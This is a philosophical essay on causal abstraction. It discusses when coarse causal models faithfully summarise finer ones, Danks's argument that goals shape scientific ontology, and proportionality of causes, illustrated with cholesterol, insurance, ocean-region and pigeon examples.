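Most coarse models in science do not agree exactly with finer ones. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, give the example of the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The law is inaccurate for real gases but extremely useful for understanding and controlling them.

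Their main example is El Niño, a climate pattern in the Pacific. Chalupka and colleagues had earlier looked for a coarse description of winds and sea temperatures over the equatorial Pacific. They wanted the coarse wind variable, whichever detailed wind pattern gave rise to its value, to have a definite effect on the coarse temperature variable. One of the temperature categories they found matched El Niño, which climate scientists usually define by the average temperature in a rectangle of ocean. But the coarse model's predictions were only approximately right.

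The general method is to choose the coarse variable by looking at effects. Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona, in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), build coarse variables from causal classes. Two fine states belong to the same class if bringing about either one gives the effect the same probabilities. In the invented cholesterol example, two pairs of levels belong to the same class if they have the same value of

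2 · LDL − HDL

Raising this score by one unit raises the risk of heart disease by 0.1 points, no matter how one raises it. The score therefore has a definite effect, even though it is as coarse as total cholesterol, which also replaces two numbers with one. Total cholesterol lacks a definite effect because of which information it discards, not how much.

When no exact coarse variable is available, one can measure how far a coarse model is from exact. Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, compare the result of intervening and then coarse-graining with the result of coarse-graining and then intervening. They define the abstraction error as the largest distance between the two distributions over all the coarse model's interventions and outcomes. An error of zero means the fine and coarse models agree exactly.

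The size of the error depends on the ways people can change their total cholesterol. Suppose a coarse model predicts that risk rises by 1 point whenever total cholesterol rises by 20. If LDL can account for anywhere from none to all of the increase, the true effect lies between −2 and +4 points, so the prediction can be off by up to 3 points. If LDL always accounts for between 40% and 60% of the increase, the true effect lies between +0.4 and +1.6 points, and the error is at most 0.6 points. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country where diets are similar but misleading in one where they vary.

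### Abstractions that lose information

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, show how to reason with a coarse variable even when the states it merges have different effects. Earlier definitions rule this out with the abstract invariance condition, which forbids merging fine values that have different consequences for the coarse model. Xia and Bareinboim drop the condition because researchers can rarely check it and simplified data often violate it.

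In their example, two equally common insurance companies sell three plans. The chance that the insurer approves a claim depends only on the plan, and is 90% for plans 1 and 3 and 10% for plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive.

| Share of customers | Plan 1 (cheap) | Plan 2 (cheap) | Plan 3 (expensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Company B | 10% | 40% | 50% |

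If an analyst merges plans 1 and 2 into "cheap", then do(cheap) is ambiguous, because it could lead to an approval rate of 90% or 10%. Xia and Bareinboim resolve this by treating a coarse intervention as a random choice among the fine ones, with the probabilities that the fine ones already have given their causes. A customer of company A who gets a cheap plan has plan 1 with a probability of 80%, so the chance of approval is 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 74%. For company B it is 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 26%. The average effect of do(cheap) is then an approval rate of 50%. (Xia and Bareinboim print 59.6%, because they weight the companies by 70% and 30% although their model makes them equally common.)

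They call the resulting coarse model a projected abstraction. It keeps the lost information as a hidden variable, which here records whether a cheap plan is plan 1 or plan 2. They prove that, once each coarse intervention has this probabilistic meaning, one can always construct from the fine model a projected abstraction that agrees with it on every question about the coarse variables.

The merging changes the causal graph. The fine graph is Company → Plan → Approval, in which the company affects approval only through the plan. In the coarse graph, the company still affects approval among customers with cheap plans, so the graph needs an additional arrow from Company to Approval. This makes Company a possible confounder, which it was not in the fine graph.

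Suppose company A sold cheap plans to 80% of its customers and company B to 20%, with the same proportions of plans 1 and 2 among each company's cheap plans as before. Company A would then have 80% of the customers with cheap plans, and the approval rate among all customers with cheap plans would be 0.8 · 0.74 + 0.2 · 0.26 = 64%. But do(cheap) would still lead to a rate of 50%, which an analyst could find only by adjusting for the company. An analyst who treated the three plans as separate values would not need to adjust for anything. Merging the values of one variable can thus create the kind of structure that makes Simpson's paradox possible.

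Xia and Bareinboim give rules for drawing the coarse graph. If Z causes X, X causes Y, and X merges values with different effects, then Z needs an arrow to Y. If X instead causes both Z and Y, then Z and Y need a hidden common cause, because both depend on the information lost in the merging. With these additions, researchers can work out a coarse effect from the data exactly when a standard method, such as the back-door criterion, can identify it from the graph.

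They tested the rules on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the digit influenced the image and the image determined a label for its colour. A coarse variable recorded only whether the image was light or dark. A model without the additional arrow from digit to label failed to learn the correct probabilities even with more data. A model with the arrow improved as the data increased and was more accurate than a model that used the full images.

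Xia and Bareinboim's effects are definite, but they depend on the current mix of fine values, much as an average effect depends on the mix of people in a population. If company A started giving all its cheap-plan customers plan 2, the approval rate under do(cheap) would fall from 50% to 18%, although no plan had changed. Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge that one could assign the probabilities in other ways. Their choice suits a customer who asks for a cheap plan and lets the company pick one. It would not suit a doctor who intends to raise total cholesterol with a particular diet, because the diet determines the proportions of LDL and HDL.

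### When available actions determine the causal direction

In Janzing and Garrido Mejia's most striking example, even the direction of causation between two coarse variables depends on what people can do. There are four fine variables. X<sub>1</sub> causes Y<sub>1</sub>, and Y<sub>2</sub> causes X<sub>2</sub>, with the equations

Y<sub>1</sub> = X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> = Y<sub>2</sub>

The coarse variables are the average of X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> and the average of Y<sub>1</sub> and Y<sub>2</sub>. For example, X could stand for wages and Y for prices, with prices following wages in one industry and wages following prices in another.

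| Action | Change in average X | Change in average Y |
|---|---|---|
| Raise X<sub>1</sub> by 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Raise Y<sub>1</sub> by 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Raise Y<sub>2</sub> by 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Raise X<sub>2</sub> by 2 | +1 | 0 |

Someone who can act only on X<sub>1</sub> and Y<sub>1</sub> will find that changing average X also changes average Y, but that they can change average Y without changing average X. They will conclude that average X causes average Y. Someone who can act only on X<sub>2</sub> and Y<sub>2</sub> will conclude that average Y causes average X. Each conclusion correctly predicts the results of that person's actions. Janzing and Garrido Mejia infer that the causal direction between the averages depends on the available actions and "is not a property of the system alone".

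They turn this into a definition that starts from a set of elementary actions. X causes Y if every action in the set either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes that relation.

They apply the definition to an urn of red and blue balls. The available actions are to exchange a ball for one of the other color and to add or remove a red ball. An exchange changes both numbers but preserves their sum, while adding or removing a red ball changes only the number of red balls. By the definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red balls. If people could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the causal direction would reverse.

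Many people would say that neither number causes the other and that only the actions are causes. Janzing and Garrido Mejia agree that this view avoids hard conceptual problems, but they object that it gives up on understanding the causal relations inside a system. Economists, for example, want to know how national income affects employment, not just how various policies affect both.

Neither coarse graph for the averages passes the stricter tests. Schooltink and Zennaro require that the groups of fine variables form a graph without loops. Here one arrow goes from the X group to the Y group and another goes back, so this grouping is not allowed. Janzing and Garrido Mejia doubt, however, that real macro-variables such as national income satisfy any such test, because their effects depend so much on how one changes them. If they are right, accepting only strict abstractions would mean giving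 up many ordinary causal claims about the economy.

The example shows more about the averages than about the fine variables. Both people can agree that X<sub>1</sub> causes Y<sub>1</sub> and that Y<sub>2</sub> causes X<sub>2</sub>, and the fine model explains why they reached different conclusions. Someone who thinks the finest level is privileged could therefore say that only the fine arrows are objective and that the coarse ones are summaries for people with limited abilities.

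### How many coarse models pass?

A coarse model that passes one of these tests is faithful to a particular finer model, but it need not be the only faithful model or the best one. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that every model is an exact transformation of itself, and that an exact transformation of an exact transformation is also exact. In the election example, one model can record all 99 votes, another the three group totals, and a third only the total vote. If people can change only the advertisements, all three models give the same probabilities for the total vote after any choice of advertisements.

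The finest of these models is therefore no more accurate than the others for predicting the total. The model with only the total is useless for predicting how a particular group will vote, but it is still not wrong. Rubenstein and colleagues offer no criterion for choosing among exact transformations, and the choice must depend on something other than faithfulness, such as the decision the model is supposed to inform.

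The tests also do not show that the finer model is privileged, because it may be a coarse version of a still finer one. Rubenstein and colleagues' mathematics only compares one model with another, so it does not establish their claim that there is "no such thing as a 'correct' model". It is compatible both with a finest model to which all the others are faithful and with an endless series of finer models.

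The tests also require someone to decide which interventions and outcomes matter. Beckers and Halpern describe the permitted interventions as those "that we care about for some reason or other", such as those under our control. Whether a variable has a definite effect also depends on the outcome. In the invented example, the score 2 · LDL − HDL has a definite effect on heart disease and total cholesterol does not, but the reverse would be true for an outcome to which LDL and HDL contributed equally.

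## What is Danks's argument that the best description depends on the goal?

We have to decide which interventions and outcomes matter before we can test whether a coarse variable has a definite effect. In *Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology*, David Danks (2015) argues more broadly that goals partly determine which scientific theory is best, and therefore which objects science gives us reason to believe in. A theory's ontology is the set of objects that exist according to that theory.

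The argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody can directly inspect the world's higher-level objects, such as species, mental states or regions of the ocean, to see which of them exist.
2. We therefore have to infer what exists from our best scientific theories.
3. Which theory is best depends partly on our goals.
4. So two theories of the same domain can each be best for some scientifically plausible goal and yet posit incompatible objects.

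Danks calls this goal-dependent pluralism. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Scientists want theories that predict, explain and guide action, and the theory that predicts best may not be the one that guides action best. If we should believe in the objects of our best theory, and two theories are each best for a different goal, we seem to have equally good reason to believe in both sets of objects.

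The conclusion is only that such cases can occur. One ontology might still be best for every purpose, a possibility the philosopher Philip Kitcher left open when he made a similar argument in 2001. Danks therefore adds two case studies in which different goals do favour incompatible objects.

According to Danks, the pluralism arises simply because we cannot know the world's objects directly, not because of people's limited memories, their values or the way they organise science. An investigator with a perfect memory would face the same problem if they still had to infer which objects exist from the success of theories.

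Danks mostly leaves physics aside because some metaphysicians think there are other ways to investigate the fundamental constituents of nature, though many of the argument's steps may apply to physics too. Danks also concedes that the argument may have little influence on people who hold that every higher-level object is necessarily just the sum of its parts. Someone who privileges the level of particles and regards all larger objects as convenient groupings of them can therefore accept the case studies and keep that view.

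### Variables for predicting and variables for acting

The first case study uses simulations and theoretical analyses of artificial causal systems, and draws on Stephen Fancsali's 2013 dissertation, *Constructing Variables That Support Causal Inference*. An investigator has a set of raw variables, R, and constructs a new set, C, as functions of R in order to make predictions about a target, T.

Danks compares two standards for choosing C. C<sub>Obs</sub> is the set that best predicts T when someone observes C, and C<sub>Int</sub> is the set that best predicts T after someone intervenes on C. These sets differ in Fancsali's systems, so an investigator who believes in the variables of the best model will believe in different variables depending on the standard.

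An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a school records how much each student studies and how often each student answers other students' questions. Study improves understanding, and students who understand more answer more questions. In suitable units,

Understanding = Study + chance

Answers = Understanding + chance

where Study and the two chance terms are independent and each has a variance of one. The school wants a single number that tells it about a student's understanding.

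| Constructed variable | Variation in understanding that it predicts | Effect on understanding of raising it by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 50% | +1 |
| Answers | 67% | 0 |
| Average of study and answers | 75% | +1 if students study more, 0 if they only answer more |

The average is the best predictor, so it suits a teacher who wants to know which students need help. But it is ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol. A teacher who raised the average by telling students to answer more questions would not improve their understanding. Study is a worse predictor but has a definite effect, so it suits a teacher who wants to know what to change.

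To predict the result of an intervention, an investigator also needs to know the direction of causation, which a correlation between C and T does not show. A variable less correlated with the target can therefore be more useful for planning an intervention, if the investigator can learn its causal relation to the target from the data.

Predicting the result of an intervention can mean predicting the level of T afterward or the change in T, and Fancsali considered both. In the school example, one more unit of study raises any student's understanding by one unit, so a teacher can predict the change without knowing anything else about the student. To predict the level, the teacher also needs to know where the student started, and the number of questions answered is good evidence of that. Danks reports that incompatible ontologies emerged whether Fancsali tried to predict the level or the change.

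Danks counts the raw variables as one possible choice of C, so an investigator doesn't have to construct new variables when the raw ones already contain all the information. In the school example, the raw variables work well for both purposes. A teacher who keeps both records and knows the graph Study → Understanding → Answers can take the average to find struggling students and then ask them to study more.

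The example therefore shows that no single summary is best for both goals, but not that the more detailed model is worse for either. Coarse variables have an advantage when there are many raw variables and little data. If a school's software recorded 1,000 kinds of mouse click for only 200 students, nobody could reliably estimate a separate weight for each kind. The school would have to combine the clicks into fewer variables, and the best way to do that would depend on whether it wanted to predict or to intervene.

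### Two maps of one ocean

The second case study comes from real research on dividing the ocean into regions. Climate scientists use ocean indices, which summarise conditions over part of the ocean, to help predict weather on distant land. For example, the Southern Oscillation is a seesaw in air pressure across the tropical Pacific that is associated with rainfall in many countries. Other researchers look for indices in the data, as Michael Steinbach and colleagues did in a 2003 paper that Danks cites, using clustering to group places that behave alike.

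Danks argues that different goals here favour incompatible divisions of the ocean. A simplified, invented case shows how this could happen even when both goals are predictions. Suppose an ocean has a western, a middle and an eastern patch, whose temperatures vary independently and by the same amount. Rainfall on one coast depends on the sum of the western and middle temperatures, and rainfall on another depends on the sum of the middle and eastern temperatures. Forecasters want a two-region map and record only each region's average temperature.

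| Map | Variation in rainfall predicted on the first coast | Variation in rainfall predicted on the second coast |
|---|---|---|
| Middle patch joined to the west | 100% | 75% |
| Middle patch joined to the east | 75% | 100% |
| Three separate patches | 100% | 100% |

Forecasters on the two coasts would draw different maps, and no map with two regions could satisfy both. Neither map is more detailed than the other, so a general preference for finer descriptions would not favour either one. But a map with three regions would be best for both coasts if the forecasters had the resources to measure and analyse the extra region.

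Danks points out that nobody can yet intervene directly on an ocean index. In Fancsali's artificial systems, an experimenter can change a variable and see what happens to the target. Climate scientists cannot warm one region of an ocean on its own, so they have to judge the competing maps by other means, such as predictive accuracy.

### How goals affect what people learn

Danks develops the view further in "Safe-and-Substantive Perspectivism", a chapter of *Understanding Perspectivism* (2020), edited by Massimi and McCoy. Perspectivism is roughly the view that scientific knowledge is always knowledge from some perspective. Danks thinks such a view is unsafe if it makes science depend on the peculiarities of individual scientists, so that there are as many sciences as scientists, and insubstantial if it says only that science is done by human beings. He tries to avoid both problems by deriving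 perspectives from people's concepts and goals.

Danks argues that a sensible learner's goals should affect what it learns, whereas many psychologists assume that goals matter only when people use what they have learned, and that learning itself simply reflects the world. Suppose a system should choose the same option whenever an object is between 0 and 2 cm long. Recording the exact length is no more valuable than recording that it falls in this range.

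Some inaccuracy can even help. In the same example, Danks says that if the system's decisions are subject to random error, it should perceive a length of 1.9 cm as closer to 1.5 cm. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 cm. A system that represents the length accurately will treat the object as longer than 2 cm about 31% of the time, whereas one that represents it as 1.5 cm will do so less than 1% of the time. The shift would bring no noticeable benefit if the boundary were at 10 cm, and it would be harmful if the task were to cut a box to fit the object.

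Experiments suggest that goals affect learning. Danks's chapter reports studies by Sarah Wellen and Danks in which people saw several sequences of numbers. Some had to find the sequence with the highest average, and others the one with the lowest. People looking for the highest average learned little about the sequences of low numbers. They failed to distinguish sequences that people easily told apart when the difference mattered to their goal. Only the goal varied between participants, so it must explain the difference in what they learned.

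York Hagmayer and colleagues found a similar effect for causal knowledge. People who had to learn to control a changing system learned relatively little about its causal structure, although people who had to learn the structure did so without trouble. The first group could therefore manage with a coarser model that related their actions to the results and left out much of what happened in between.

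People in these experiments learned less, but Danks also describes cases in which people learn something false. In 1989 Paul Feltovich and colleagues reported that many doctors believed the heart's size affects its strength in congestive heart failure, when a change in strength actually changes the size.

The correct direction was already known, and doctors could easily have looked it up. But the mistake did not affect any treatment then available, and it fitted what the doctors knew about other muscles. Danks concludes that doctors who wanted to diagnose and treat patients with as little mental effort as possible were right to learn the falsehood.

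This is a good example of a false model that serves a purpose, but the false model is no coarser than the correct one. Both have the same two variables and differ only in the direction of the arrow. The false model is also less robust. If someone invented a device that changed the heart's size directly, the doctors' model would wrongly predict a change in the heart's strength, while the correct model would work for both the device and the old treatments. Someone who does not know which treatments will be invented therefore has a good reason to prefer the correct model.

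Concepts also influence what people perceive. Adults whose first language does not distinguish certain speech sounds often find it hard to hear the difference, and people who do distinguish "r" from "l" hear a sound halfway between them as closer to one or the other than it is. Concepts vary with expertise. Danks cites a 1997 study in which park maintenance workers, who have to consider where trees grow, had different concepts of trees from taxonomists, who study how trees are related. These concepts led the two groups to reason differently, and there was no simple way to translate one group's concepts into the other's.

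The tree experts are closer than the doctors to the kind of pluralism Danks has in mind. Neither group of tree experts is simply mistaken, since a tree has both a biological ancestry and a place where it grows. But this also means that the two classifications do not contradict each other, and a sufficiently detailed database could record both facts about every tree.

### How far does this favour coarse models?

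None of these examples shows that a coarse causal model is more useful than a correct finer one that takes no effort or resources to learn, store or use. In the length example, the exact measurement is as good as the coarse record for choosing the right option, unless the system is prone to error. Keeping three ocean patches is as good as either map with two. The people who learned to control a system might have done just as well if they had also understood it.

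The examples do support the more modest claim that a coarse model can be the best choice for someone with limited data, time or memory, and that the best coarse model may depend on the goal. But this claim depends on human limits, whereas Danks wants the pluralism to follow simply from our lack of direct access to the world's objects. That lack of access makes it uncertain which objects exist, but it does not by itself give a coarse model any practical advantage over a fine one.

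Danks comes closer to a general argument against a finest level in an earlier paper, *Moving from Levels & Reduction to Dimensions & Constraints* (2013), where he writes that "there is no complete theory that incorporates everything". For example, suppose a model of human arithmetic predicts that people will answer 93 when asked for the sum of 76 and 17, and someone answers 83. This counts against the model if it is supposed to cover mistakes due to distraction, but not if it deliberately leaves them out. We can't tell from the equations alone which kind of model it is.

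The paper mainly criticizes the habit of arranging theories of the mind in levels. In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished a computational level (the problem a system solves), an algorithmic level (the steps by which it solves the problem), and an implementational level (the physical parts that carry out those steps). Danks objects that this scheme ties together three things that can vary separately: how much of a theory is supposed to correspond to something real, how closely the theory is supposed to match actual behaviour, and whether the behaviour is supposed to be optimal.

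For example, one model of how people learn about causes might give the conclusions that people ought to draw. A second model could use the same equations only to describe the conclusions people actually draw. The second model has no place among Marr's levels, since it neither justifies those conclusions nor describes the steps that produce them. Danks recommends placing theories in a space with several dimensions and asking how they constrain one another, instead of asking which reduces to which.

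If Danks is right, theories of the mind cannot all be placed in a single ranking from least to most detailed. But this does not rule out a privileged level of detail for causal models. Two causal models can match in their claims about reality, accuracy and optimality and differ only in their level of detail. For example, one might record doses and the other only whether a patient received the treatment. We can still ask whether the more detailed model is better.

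Danks's argument in the 2020 chapter does not rely on Simpson's paradox either. The chapter never mentions the paradox, so the connection has to come from the structure of the two problems. In Simpson's table, a doctor who wants to predict a patient's recovery may need a different probability from a doctor who wants to improve it. This resembles the difference between C<sub>Obs</sub> and C<sub>Int</sub>, but a single causal graph can provide both probabilities.

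### Could truth be the only goal?

In the 2020 chapter, Danks argues that truth cannot be the goal that guides scientific learning, because we have no independent standpoint from which to check whether a theory is getting closer to it. Scientists have to rely on things they can check, such as predictions. This is his reply to the natural objection that science has only one goal, to discover the truth. If that were so, everyone would use the same standard for the best theory, and no theory could be best because of a useful falsehood.

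This reply shows that we need indirect evidence of truth, but we can aim at something we cannot observe, as a sailor in fog can steer towards a harbour by compass. A scientist could value successful predictions, explanations and interventions only as signs that a theory is true. If these successes favoured different theories, the scientist would conclude that the evidence was mixed, not that each theory was best in its own way.

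Scientists often use several methods and hope that they will converge on the same answer. When they do, it is reasonable to think that the methods are tracking something true. Danks accepts this, and even allows that learning the truth might turn out to be the best way to satisfy scientists' mixture of goals. But we have no particular reason to expect that in advance, and no way to test it.

Danks argues that scientists could converge on a single best theory even if the best theory depends on their goals, because there is usually one best theory for any given goal or mixture of goals. If all the forecasters in the ocean example lived on the first coast, they would agree on the map that joined the middle patch to the west. Their agreement would reflect their shared interest in that coast's weather as well as the structure of the ocean. Agreement between people with different goals would be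 better evidence that their description did not depend on any of those goals.

Some philosophers doubt that a theory's success is ever good evidence that its objects exist. The historian and philosopher Larry Laudan, for example, pointed to successful past theories whose central objects turned out not to exist. Danks responds that people who accept such objections have already given up the purely epistemic goal of finding out what is true, so they don't need to be persuaded that science can have several goals that bear on ontology. But they may also reject the second premise of Danks's argument, because if success is not evidence for a theory's objects, the success of two theories gives us no reason to believe in the objects of either.

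Another way to avoid pluralism is to combine all the goals into one by weighting each one. Danks grants that this is worth exploring, but he knows of no concrete version and does not see what could justify one set of weights over another. The weights would probably also vary between contexts and scientific fields.

The ocean maps illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a government gives the forecasts for the first coast a weight of w and those for the second a weight of 1 − w. The map that joins the middle patch to the west then has a score of

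100w + 75(1 − w) = 75 + 25w

while the other map has a score of 100 − 25w. The first map is better if w is more than one half and worse if it is less. Weighting produces a single winner, but the winner depends on how much the government cares about each coast. Weights could restore a privileged description only if something other than people's interests determined them.

The map with three patches would be the best choice whatever the weights, as long as its added drawback did not matter. Goals therefore affect the choice most when every available description involves a sacrifice. Believers in a privileged level can reply to Danks that a complete and correct model would be at least as good as every other description for every goal, so no disagreement about weights could make it worse than them. Danks can answer that nobody has such a model, and that we could not recognise it if we did.

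### Are there several sets of objects or only several models?

Danks calls the view pluralism about ontology, but in the 2015 paper he deliberately sets aside whether the objects of the best theories are fully real. He requires only that they deserve "some type or degree of status". Massimi and McCoy write in the introduction to their volume that its case studies involve a plurality of epistemic goals and do not suggest that perspectives create facts.

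It is also unclear how the objects are incompatible. Both regions that contain the middle patch are stretches of water, and both exist. Likewise, a student has both an amount of study and an average of study and answers. The two maps conflict only if each is supposed to give the one correct division of the ocean, or if regions may not overlap. Someone who thinks that larger objects are just sums of smaller ones could accept all of these objects at once, which may be why Danks does not expect to persuade such people.

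Scientific models can conflict more directly than this. Chakravartty (2010) discusses the example of water in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*. Scientists model water as a continuous fluid to explain how it flows, but as a collection of particles to explain how a chemical spreads through it. Water cannot be both continuous and made of particles, yet each model is useful for its own purpose, so the case seems to support perspectivism.

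Chakravartty, writing five years before Danks's paper on ontology, argues that it does not. The models are informative about water's dispositions, or how it tends to behave in particular circumstances. It is a fact from every perspective that water flows one way around a solid object and that a chemical spreads through it in another way. Similarly, salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water already saturated with salt, and nobody needs to conclude from this that salt is soluble from one perspective and insoluble from another.

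Chakravartty also compares models to maps of the world. The Mercator projection approximates the shapes of land masses better, while the Peters projection better approximates their relative sizes. Both are distorted, and which is better depends on the user's purpose. But we can call a map more or less accurate only because the land masses have shapes and sizes that do not depend on any map.

This criticism applies to some forms of perspectivism more than to others. Chakravartty distinguishes the claim that we can know only perspectival facts because the rest are beyond our reach from the claim that there are no other facts. Danks's argument is closer to the first because it starts from what we cannot inspect. It is also compatible with knowledge of dispositions. From every perspective, it is a fact that the average of study and answers predicts 75% of the variation in understanding, and that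 asking students to answer more questions will not help them. Danks needs to add only that people with different goals have reason to use different variables.

Knowledge of dispositions would not automatically establish a privileged level, because a list of everything water tends to do in various circumstances could include facts at every level of detail. Chakravartty points out that the molecular structure of salt and water explains why salt dissolves in some circumstances and not in others, which makes the molecular description look more basic. But Chakravartty does not think we need such an explanation to have knowledge that is independent of perspective. For example, we know that light behaves like a wave in certain experiments even if we have no deeper account of why it behaves differently in others.

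### Does goal-dependence lead to relativism?

Danks argues that the best theory depends on people's goals, but he denies that this lets anyone justify any theory by choosing a suitable goal. Once someone has specified a goal, typically only one set of concepts and theories, or very few, will serve it best. People cannot simply invent this set, because the world "gets a say". In the ocean example, residents of the first coast can choose which rainfall to predict, but not which patches of ocean affect it.

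Two people with the same concepts and goals share the same perspective, whatever their personal histories. Danks expects most scientists in a field to have similar perspectives, because their training and minds are similar. People can also judge a perspective by a standard from outside it. For example, someone who thinks every scientific theory should make accurate predictions can apply that test to a theory that its supporters value mainly for its explanations.

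Danks considers the objection that if different goals led to different concepts, scientists with different goals should find it hard to communicate, yet they seem to debate perfectly well. Danks replies that they sometimes do talk past one another. In cognitive science, for example, some researchers want to show that a mental process is a rational way to cope with limited abilities, while others want to describe precisely the steps people go through. Both groups say they are explaining how the mind works, but they disagree about what counts as a good explanation.

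This example suggests that goals affect which theories scientists accept, but not that the disagreements are permanent. The two groups could recognise that they are asking different questions. One theory might even answer both questions, if the steps people actually go through turned out to be a rational way to use their limited abilities.

In *The Ontology of Causation*, the philosopher Zili Dong suggests that we can read Danks as following another philosopher, Rudolf Carnap. On this reading, goals can matter without making causal facts subjective. Carnap distinguished two kinds of question about what exists. Internal questions arise within a framework, a system of terms and rules for describing some part of the world, and we can answer them by observation or logic. External questions concern the framework as a whole. Carnap held that these are practical questions about whether to adopt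 the framework, so no answer to them is true or false.

In causal models, the choice of variables is part of the framework. Our goals determine whether to describe people as smokers and non-smokers or by how many cigarettes they smoke. But Dong argues that once we have chosen the variables Smoking and Lung cancer, whether one causes the other is an objective matter. The choice of framework is not arbitrary either, because if one framework gives doctors better control over public health than another, it must be connected to the world in a way the other is not.

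This fits Danks's claim that the world constrains which theory is best for a given goal. But Carnap's view is more radical than Danks's argument requires. Carnap holds that it makes no sense to ask which framework is true independently of all frameworks. Danks claims only that we cannot check this directly, and leaves open how real the objects of our theories are. A person could therefore accept Danks's argument and still believe that the ocean has one true division into regions, which nobody can identify.

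Neither Danks nor Dong ranks the goals. Danks says that if we think every scientific perspective should aim at prediction, we can criticise a perspective that fails to predict, but someone who does not share this aim could reject the criticism. Such disputes are rarer because scientists have similar training and minds, but this similarity does not resolve them. Goal-dependence is therefore a limited form of relativism, in which it is an objective fact which model is best for a given goal, but "best" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the goal.

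Danks also allows that theories for different goals may resist unification, but doubts, in a note to the 2020 chapter, that this is a problem. The note cites "Unifiability of Pragmatic Theories" for the argument that someone who accepts goal-dependence will almost always have as much unification as they want or need. In the school example, if the school wants both to find struggling students and to help them, it has a reason to keep both of its records and the graph that connects them. For Danks, that reason comes from the school's goals, whereas a believer in a privileged level would say the graph is the better description even if the school only wanted to find the students.

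## Does each effect have a cause at just the right level of detail?

If people's goals determine which variables are best, as Danks argues, there may be no right amount of detail for a causal model. Some philosophers have proposed that the effect determines how detailed its cause should be, regardless of people's goals. On this view, a good cause contains enough detail to account for the effect and no more. Stephen Yablo introduced this idea, called proportionality, in 1992.

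Yablo imagines a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck only at red things. (McDonald's pigeon Alice pecked only at scarlet things.) Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. It seems right to say that she pecked because the target was red. "Because it was scarlet" seems too specific, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red. "Because it was coloured" seems too general, since she would have ignored a blue target.

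### Two versions of the test

Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, makes this precise with the idea of screening off. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first occurred without the second. A proportional cause meets two conditions:

1. No less detailed version of the cause screens it off. (The effect required this much.)
2. The cause screens off every more detailed version of itself. (This much was enough.)

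"Scarlet" fails the first condition because "red" screens it off. Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been another shade of red, such as crimson. "Coloured" fails the second because it does not screen off "red". She would not have pecked if the target had been coloured but not red. "Red" meets both conditions, because it screens off every shade of red and nothing more general screens it off.

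Woodward adapted the idea to variables and interventions. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) quotes a 2010 version with two requirements. A causal claim should give accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would be different, and it should give no other information, so that every change in the cause's value changes the effect.

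| Cause variable | Is it accurate about when Sophie pecks? | Does every change in its value change the pecking? |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet or not | No, because she also pecks at crimson | No |
| Coloured or not | No, because she ignores blue | No |
| The exact shade | Yes | No, because changing scarlet to crimson makes no difference |
| Red or not | Yes | Yes |

*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* extends the test to causes that only change the probability of an effect. The right variable then has one value for each of Chalupka and colleagues' causal classes. For Sophie, these classes are the red hues and all other hues. In general, the proportional cause is the coarsest variable that has a definite effect. In the invented cholesterol example, it is the score 2 · LDL − HDL.

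### When the coarser cause is better

Yablo wanted to defend mental causes against the worry that a person's brain state fully accounts for a wince, leaving the pain no causal role. Suppose the person would still have winced if different neural activity had underlain the same pain. Then the pain screens off the particular brain state, so the pain is the better candidate for the cause.

A survey, *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, applies the same reasoning to an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A peg fails to fit into a hole because the peg is square and the hole is round. The exact arrangement of their atoms also guarantees that the peg won't fit, but so would any other arrangement that gave them the same shapes.

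Proportionality therefore gives us a reason to prefer a coarse model even when a finer one is available, whereas the tests for exact transformation and abstraction can show only that the two models agree. Proportionality also explains why no single level of detail suits every effect. Suppose Sophie pecked twice at scarlet things and once at other red things. "Red or not" would still be the right variable for whether she pecks, but for the number of pecks we would need "scarlet, another red, or not red".

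Yablo holds that a cause must be proportional to its effect, so on his view the scarlet colour did not cause the pecking. This seems too strict. Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagine a quantity Y that equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is in fact 3, then surely X's being 3 caused Y to be 6, even though 22 would have given the same result. Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, add that we may want to know what happens if we give the pigeon scarlet food. It would be absurd to answer "nothing" on the grounds that scarlet is not proportional to anything she does.

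Woodward treats proportionality as a matter of degree, and in a post on The Brains Blog, *Proportionality* (2021), he distinguishes two faults in causal claims. A claim can state a dependence that does not exist, such as that Sophie would peck at any coloured target, or omit one that does, as when someone mentions scarlet but not the other reds. Only the first fault makes a claim false. On this more plausible view, the claim that scarlet made Sophie peck is true but a worse explanation than the claim about red. Proportionality therefore ranks true causal claims and does not show that only one level has real causes.

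### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall argues that Woodward's 2010 rule does not favour the coarser explanation even in Sophie's case. The rule seems to favour "red" because people compare "red" with badly chosen alternatives. A variable with just two values, scarlet and cyan, is more specific than "red or not" but passes the test equally well. It describes both colours accurately, and every change in its value changes the effect. Changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops Sophie from pecking, and changing it back makes her peck again.

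One can construct such a variable for any event that depends on something an intervention could change. Its first value describes what actually happened before the event, in as much detail as one likes, and its second describes another state, in equal detail, that would have prevented the event.

An obvious remedy is to require the variable to cover every way in which the effect could come about or fail to. Franklin-Hall calls this exhaustivity. It rules out scarlet or cyan, which says nothing about crimson or green, but it also rules out "red or not". Sophie might also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated part of her brain. The variable that covers all these possibilities has the values

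shown red, or fed, or tickled, or stimulated

and

none of these

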